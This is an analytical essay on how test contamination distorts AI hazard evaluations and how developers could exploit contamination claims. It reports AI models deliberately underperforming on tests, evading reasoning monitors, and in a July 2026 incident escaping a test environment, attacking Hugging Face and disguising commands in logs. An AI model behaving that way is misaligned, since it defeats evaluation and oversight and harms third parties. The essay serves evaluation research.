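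If Astra's biology scores came mainly from memory of published protocols, it should have done well on ProtocolQA and failed the unpublished tests. Its low ProtocolQA score is good evidence that it doesn't repair published protocols as well as a strong expert does, but poor evidence that it can't help a novice, because it passed the unpublished tests. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biological capability as a precaution.

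A very low score can also be a sign of a flawed test. In another OpenAI test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one would bind from a label containing "single_true". Astra scored 0% despite this possible clue, and so did a version trained not to refuse. Choosing one protein at random should be right about a fifth of the time, so unless the scoring was more complicated, zero suggests a problem with the method as well as a lack of skill. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because of the leaked clue.

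Company thresholds can also make it harder to conclude that a model has crossed them than that it hasn't. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer needs evidence of nearly the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed a high threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by citing one missing or uncertain part. A suspected leak can easily become that part.

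Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but fell short of the company's next threshold, replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It held that view "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version of the model. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels, set in advance and based on things a developer can measure, such as how much human correction the model's work needs. A contaminated high score is weak evidence that a model has crossed the final threshold, but under such a scheme it could be enough to trigger an early warning and a clean retest.

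### Leaks that make a model look safer

When a high score on a test means that the model behaved safely, a leak has the opposite effect and can make the model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose a test consists of 500 harmful requests that a model should refuse. If the requests were in the model's training data, it may have learned to refuse those 500 and little else. Discounting the result should then *raise* the assessor's estimate of the danger.

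Contamination may inflate the benchmark scores of safety filters, the separate programs that screen users' prompts and models' answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters from seven organizations, and they did far worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. The paper suggests contamination as a possible cause, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

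A perfect record on a refusal test can be weak evidence even if the test hasn't leaked. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. The worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to give no harmful answers to 520 prompts, so that result would lower a 30% estimate that the tested model is the worse one to 25%.

A model can also learn how safety tests are built without seeing any of their questions, because many papers describe such tests in detail. It might then behave well, or hide an ability, only when it recognizes the usual features of a test. Writing new questions wouldn't help if they followed the same pattern.

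Angulo and colleagues don't count this among their five types of contamination, because the model has gained no information about the answers, but the assessor still has to allow for it. In the earlier example, a low score on the clean test cut the probability of danger to 2.3%. If there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model would recognize the test and fail on purpose, a low score cuts the probability of danger only to 13.8%, and safeguards that cost a tenth as much as the harm are justified after all. They are justified whenever the chance of deliberate failure is above about 19%.

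Nobody knows the true figure for a commercial model, but OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. This finding came largely from tests that told Astra to evade its monitors, so it is evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it tends to do. A positive control can also mislead testers here. Kaur notes that if the reference model tries its best and the tested model does not, the tester will overestimate how much a failure proves.

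This also limits the argument that failing a leaked test is strong evidence of inability. If a model misses questions that weaker models learned to answer from the same leak, it may lack the ability or be failing on purpose. An assessor who sees that pattern should investigate before ruling out either explanation.

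## How can a developer exploit the distinction in either direction?

Suppose a company's safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 70% or more on the baking exam. The model in the earlier example scored 74% overall and 60% on the questions that had not leaked. The company can put the model above the threshold by reporting only the overall score, or below it by reporting only the score on the unleaked questions. Both scores are accurate and each is the right one for some claim, so a company that chooses between them after seeing the results can reach whichever conclusion it prefers.

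### Why the developer has the advantage

Only the developer can search its training data. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes searching for questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts. The company picked questions with distinctive answers and looked for exact matches in all the data used in pretraining, the main stage of training. It found most of the question-and-answer pairs there.

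Outsiders can only question the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with known fixes. GPT-5 spent 15 turns on each problem, trying to draw out details that the tested model could only have remembered. Models from all three companies reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. As with other checks for leaks, failing to find memorized details is only weak evidence that there are none.

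The developer also has a stake in the result. A high score on an advertised benchmark helps sell the model, but after a high score on a hazard test the developer may have to add safeguards that cost money and turn users away. A reputation for building dangerous models can also be useful, however, because it suggests the company's technology is ahead. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the developer's interests alone which way a result is likely to be biased.

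Sometimes the same test is used both to promote a model and to assess its risk. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework also tracks the abilities that SWE-bench Verified measures. When OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, it gave up both a selling point and a measure of risk.

### Making a model look safer

The simplest way for a developer to understate danger is to call an alarming score contaminated without giving evidence. It could say that some questions were probably in the training data, but not how many there were or how the model scored on the rest. An honest developer might say the same, because publishing hazardous questions could help attackers and because it keeps its training data secret for commercial reasons. But it could normally still publish the number of leaked questions and the scores with and without them.

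OpenAI's article on SWE-bench Verified supports its contamination claim with the prompts and the replies in which models recited the fixes. It also reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These faults had made scores too low, while leaks had made them too high. A developer that checked a hazard test only for leaks would correct errors that exaggerate a model's danger but miss faulty problems that make it look safer than it is.

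A developer can also exaggerate the effect of a real leak. On the baking exam, it could keep all 100 questions but mark every leaked answer wrong, which would give a score of 36% instead of the 60% the model got on the clean questions. This assumes the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak, which is very unlikely given its score on the others. A reader who sees only "36% after adjusting for contamination" can't tell how the developer adjusted the score.

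A developer can also accept the score but call the recalled information public and therefore harmless. This claim may help the developer legally in California, where SB 53 excludes some public information from its definition of catastrophic risk. An outsider would see the developer claim that the model adds nothing to public sources, but would see no comparison to support it. The innocent explanation is that the developer made the comparison but couldn't name the sources without directing readers to hazardous documents.

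The developer also usually chooses what to compare the model with. OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift against the tools of 2023.

One of Anthropic's trials shows how much the treatment of public information can matter. PhD biologists had to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Because the task involved a "known and published protocol", Anthropic decided to treat the result as notable only if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 errors. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which missed the target, but their protocols were significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet. The result would have counted as notable if the target had been to beat the internet-only group.

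I think it's more likely that Anthropic chose its target because a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work than because the model would miss it. Anthropic also applied its strong biological safeguards to the model, so it didn't avoid that expense when the model missed the target.

A developer could also remove a model's knowledge of what a test covers without removing its knowledge of the rest of the subject. Suppose the secret recipe has 1,000 details, the exam covers 100 of them, and the model knows 74% of the recipe. If the developer makes the model forget only the 100 tested details, its score on a free-text exam falls to zero, but it still knows 666 of the other 900 details, or about two-thirds of the whole recipe.

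An outsider would see a low score and perhaps a truthful statement that the developer had removed test material from the training data. Developers have good reason to remove it, since doing so makes benchmark scores more accurate, but they would be wrong to present this as removing the hazard. New questions on the same subject would show whether the model still had the hazardous knowledge, as would a private set like the 122 questions that Li and colleagues kept back from WMDP. A much lower score on the public questions than on the private ones would not prove bad faith, because an honest attempt at unlearning might have worked only on the examples the developer used.

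The most suspicious pattern is to discount leaked answers in hazard tests but leave them in advertised benchmarks. An outsider might see unadjusted coding scores in a launch announcement and a safety report in which the developer dismisses a high biology score as memorization. This could be innocent. Different teams may have written the two documents, or the biology test may have been meant to measure how well the model solves new problems, which would justify a discount. But memorization is usually a better reason to discount the advertised score, because memorized answers don't help a customer with a new problem but may be all an attacker needs.

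Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview was uneven in the opposite direction. The company analyzed contamination in its SWE-bench tests and CharXiv, and left out MMMU-Pro because it couldn't work out how much leaked material had affected the score. Its section on chemical and biological tests has no such analysis and calls only one test "uncontaminated". Leaving the hazard scores undiscounted could make the model look more dangerous than it is, so Anthropic wasn't playing down risk, but readers can't tell how much of the model's performance in virology came from memory.

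A developer could also have a model deliberately underperform on hazard tests, in which case it would not need to mention contamination at all.

### Making a model look more dangerous

A developer can overstate danger by counting correct answers to leaked proxy questions as proof of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a company trains a model on a copy of WMDP and then announces that its score of 95% shows expert knowledge of weapons. Because the model was trained on the questions, its score no longer indicates the more sensitive knowledge they are proxies for. The table gives three reasons a company might still want to make the announcement.

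| Motive | What an outsider would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To appear advanced | A claim that the model rivals weapons experts, based on public questions | The company has not yet been able to retest the model with private questions |
| To justify secrecy | The company withholds the model or details of its tests and cites the danger | The details really would help attackers |
| To favor rules that burden rivals | The company cites the score when it asks for legal duties that it already meets and smaller rivals would struggle to afford | It believes the danger is real, which is also why it adopted the precautions |

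In all three cases, a retest with private questions would show whether the score was a reasonable basis for the claim. A company that keeps repeating the claim without running the retest deserves less benefit of the doubt.

Overstating danger also has a drawback, because a formal danger rating commits the developer to safeguards. A company that only wanted to look advanced would do better to talk about danger in interviews than to give its model a high rating. Outsiders can check for this by comparing a company's public statements about danger with its model ratings.

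OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card presents the model as better than its predecessors on benchmarks and more useful for real questions, and also treats it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. The rating does not seem to be meant as advertising. OpenAI compares the decision to the one it made for ChatGPT Agent, when it admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and a company trying to exaggerate would have little reason to admit this.

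Safety and commercial motives can also support the same decision. Anthropic restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for developing other frontier models. The blogger thezvi considers its reasons legitimate but says they may have more to do with competition than with a fear that rivals would be less careful. An outsider would find it just as hard to separate the two motives in a dispute about a leaked test, although this restriction did not depend on one.

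### Have developers done any of this?

No system card, audit or reporting study discussed here documents a developer knowingly misusing a claim about contamination in a hazard test, in either direction. This is only weak evidence of good behavior, because proof of misuse would usually be in the developer's training data or internal messages.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that companies have done similar things with ordinary benchmarks, by testing several versions of a model to get better scores and by comparing their models with rivals' outdated results. It warns that similar problems might arise in safety testing. It also gives examples from other industries: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck concealed worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The Volkswagen and Merck cases show what companies can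 do when they control the safety evidence and profit from a good result, but they are not evidence about any AI developer.

Choices about how to report a hazard test have changed how dangerous a model appears, even without signs of bad faith. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that required picking one right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, which requires finding every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up in OpenAI's version. An innocent explanation is that SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

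The other example is Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. However, the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

### What published reports let outsiders check

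Angulo and colleagues' audit covered 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Only two of the 38 documents (5%), both benchmark papers, fully addressed direct contamination, meaning that they described a control such as checking for overlap with the training data or keeping the test private. None of the system cards mentioned direct contamination for the score under review, and none of the 38 documents addressed all five types of contamination.

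These figures probably make developers look less open than they are. To treat long and short documents alike, the audit considered only the first capability score in each, so a system card that discussed contamination in one benchmark at length would get no credit if its first score came from another. Angulo and colleagues also think that system cards lack detail mainly because they cover dozens of tests in limited space. The audit was also not entirely reliable, since its two coders agreed on direct contamination in only 69% of the cases used to measure agreement.

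STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers different information. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A report should state, for example, how many questions the test had, which version of the model took it, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

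Reed and colleagues, all of whom had helped to write STREAM, applied it to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. The last omission matters most here, because a developer that never says which result would have counted as dangerous can explain away any result afterwards.

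The comparison covers only three reports from one season, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed. They chose companies that already published more than most, so the average report at the time was probably worse. STREAM also has no criterion for contamination, so a developer could meet every requirement without saying whether the test had been in its training data.

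### Fixing the rule before the test

The most direct way to prevent a company from picking a convenient score is to have it choose the score in advance. Before giving the baking exam, the company could write: "We will compare the score on all 100 questions with the 70% threshold. If we find leaked questions, we will also report the score without them, but use it only for claims about new problems." The company could then no longer switch to the 60% after seeing the 74%.

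Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview shows how a loosely worded rule causes trouble. A model crosses the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help capable teams make weapons that would do far more harm than any past catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that, on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already give such teams significant help by making them more productive. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the policy was meant to cover a much larger step, and said it would probably revise the wording. An outsider sees a company reinterpreting its rule when a model comes close to it, but bad drafting would explain the facts just as well. A more precise rule would have avoided this ambiguity.

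Even a developer that sets the rule in advance may already know roughly what its training data contains and write a rule that it expects to favor the model. It may also discover a problem it did not foresee, in which case following the rule could give a worse answer.

Publishing any departures from the rule reduces this second difficulty. Angulo and colleagues registered their audit plan before they began and later listed where they had departed from it. For instance, only one of the two coders repeated part of the work to test consistency, because time and money ran short. They also reported that two of their three predictions had failed. A developer could likewise give its rule to an outside body before testing, then publish every later change with a reason.

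### Using one method for sales and safety

A developer that checks its advertised benchmarks for contamination could apply the same checks to its hazard tests. Anthropic's analysis of the SWE-bench tests would be a reasonable starting point. A program compared each of the model's answers with the official solution and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every possible cutoff. Publishing the whole range prevents a company from picking the most convenient cutoff. At Anthropic's main setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

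However, a method that is cautious for measuring achievement can be careless in a hazard test. Anthropic removed a problem if any of the models appeared to have memorized it, and calls this conservative because it can only make Mythos Preview's achievement look smaller. In a hazard test, the same bias toward lower scores makes the model look safer.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions without having memorized any of them, but the program wrongly flags 20 of those answers because they resemble the official ones. Removing them leaves 60 correct answers out of 80, so the score falls from 80% to 75%. Such errors will often lower the score, because right answers are more likely than wrong ones to resemble the official solutions. A developer should therefore use the same program for both kinds of test, but treat the unfiltered score as the cautious one when the subject is hazardous.

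Rewriting the questions avoids some of this difficulty. For CharXiv, Anthropic rewrote 100 questions so that each had a different answer that was about as hard to find. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the new questions than on the originals, which suggests that memorization had contributed little to the original scores, even though most of the original answers were in Anthropic's training data. Biologists could rewrite hazard questions the same way and keep the new versions private. But this tests whether a model can answer new questions, so a poor result would not show that the memorized answers are harmless.

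Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because it couldn't produce suitable new versions of enough of the questions. That is sensible for a benchmark used to advertise a model. But leaving out a hazard test for the same reason would hide possible evidence of danger, so the developer should publish the score with a warning instead.

### Publishing both scores

Readers who have both the raw score and the clean one can choose the figure that fits their question. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about safeguards in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it looks dangerous when the developer tests it without safeguards and safe when tested with them. Reviewing earlier models, they found that Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, Anthropic had reported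 only results without them for Claude 3 and 3.5, and OpenAI had reported both for o1.

OpenAI nearly did the same for contamination when it published Astra's scores on both the older and newer versions of ExploitBench, which at least gave readers reason to treat the perfect score with care.

This remedy's main weakness is that people will quote whichever number they prefer. In Anthropic's summary table, Mythos Preview has a single score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the filtered results are in a separate section. Putting both scores in the same row would make selective quotation a little harder. For the baking exam, the entry could be "74% of 100 questions; 60% of the 60 that had not leaked".

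### Who should have to prove it?

Another remedy is to require a developer who claims that a high hazard score overstates the danger to prove it. The score would count in full until the developer showed which answers had leaked into the training data and why the leak made them less dangerous. This is usually fair because the developer has the training data. It would also discourage companies from dismissing a high score with a vague mention of contamination.

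The rule works badly for advertised benchmarks, where the person asking for a discount is likely to be a customer or a rival who suspects a leak but can't search the training data. Putting the burden of proof on that person would protect an inflated score. It would be better to put it on the developer in both cases, to show that an advertised score is clean or that a hazard score deserves a discount. A developer that claims its model is dangerous based on public questions should also have to show that the result holds on private ones.

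This would produce some false alarms, since a developer may be right about a leak but unable to prove it. It could also be expensive for small companies, though they could apply temporary safeguards and retest the model with new questions, which may cost less than working out what was in the training data.

### Letting an outside body inspect the evidence

All these remedies depend on the developer telling the truth about its training data. Angulo and colleagues admit that their own disclosure form makes a missing statement obvious but can't prevent a false one. They also worry that a developer could write "controlled" without evidence in each of the form's five spaces, one for each type of contamination.

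McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too sensitive to publish, the developer should show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in its report. To check a contamination claim, the body could search the training data for the test questions and their source documents, then publish how many it found without reproducing them. It could also test the model on questions the developer has never seen.

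Outside testers already get some of the access they would need. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests in 2026 for which OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. The version SecureBio considered representative of the coming release scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model the group had tested before. This access lets testers see what a model can do, but they would also need the training data to find out which answers it had memorized.

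A closer inspection followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Angulo and colleagues, two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on site and published their findings. OpenAI had first said the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the models seemed mainly interested in how the scoring program worked. Angulo and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement, but without the investigation outsiders would have had little beyond the two companies' own accounts.

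The investigation also had weaknesses that an inspection of training data would probably share. OpenAI redacted some details, though according to the redaction summary, nothing important to the conclusions was missing. The investigators relied on OpenAI for technical information about the attack. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. They also estimated that more than 7% of the test logs contained commands that the models had disguised, so even complete records may not show everything that happened during a test.

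Searching training data would be harder in some respects, because text searches miss reworded facts and the developer could hand over an incomplete copy, by mistake or on purpose. An inspector could check for omissions by asking the model to recite documents that are missing from the copy. If the model succeeded, the copy would probably be incomplete, but failure would be only weak evidence that the copy was complete, since models don't memorize everything they train on.
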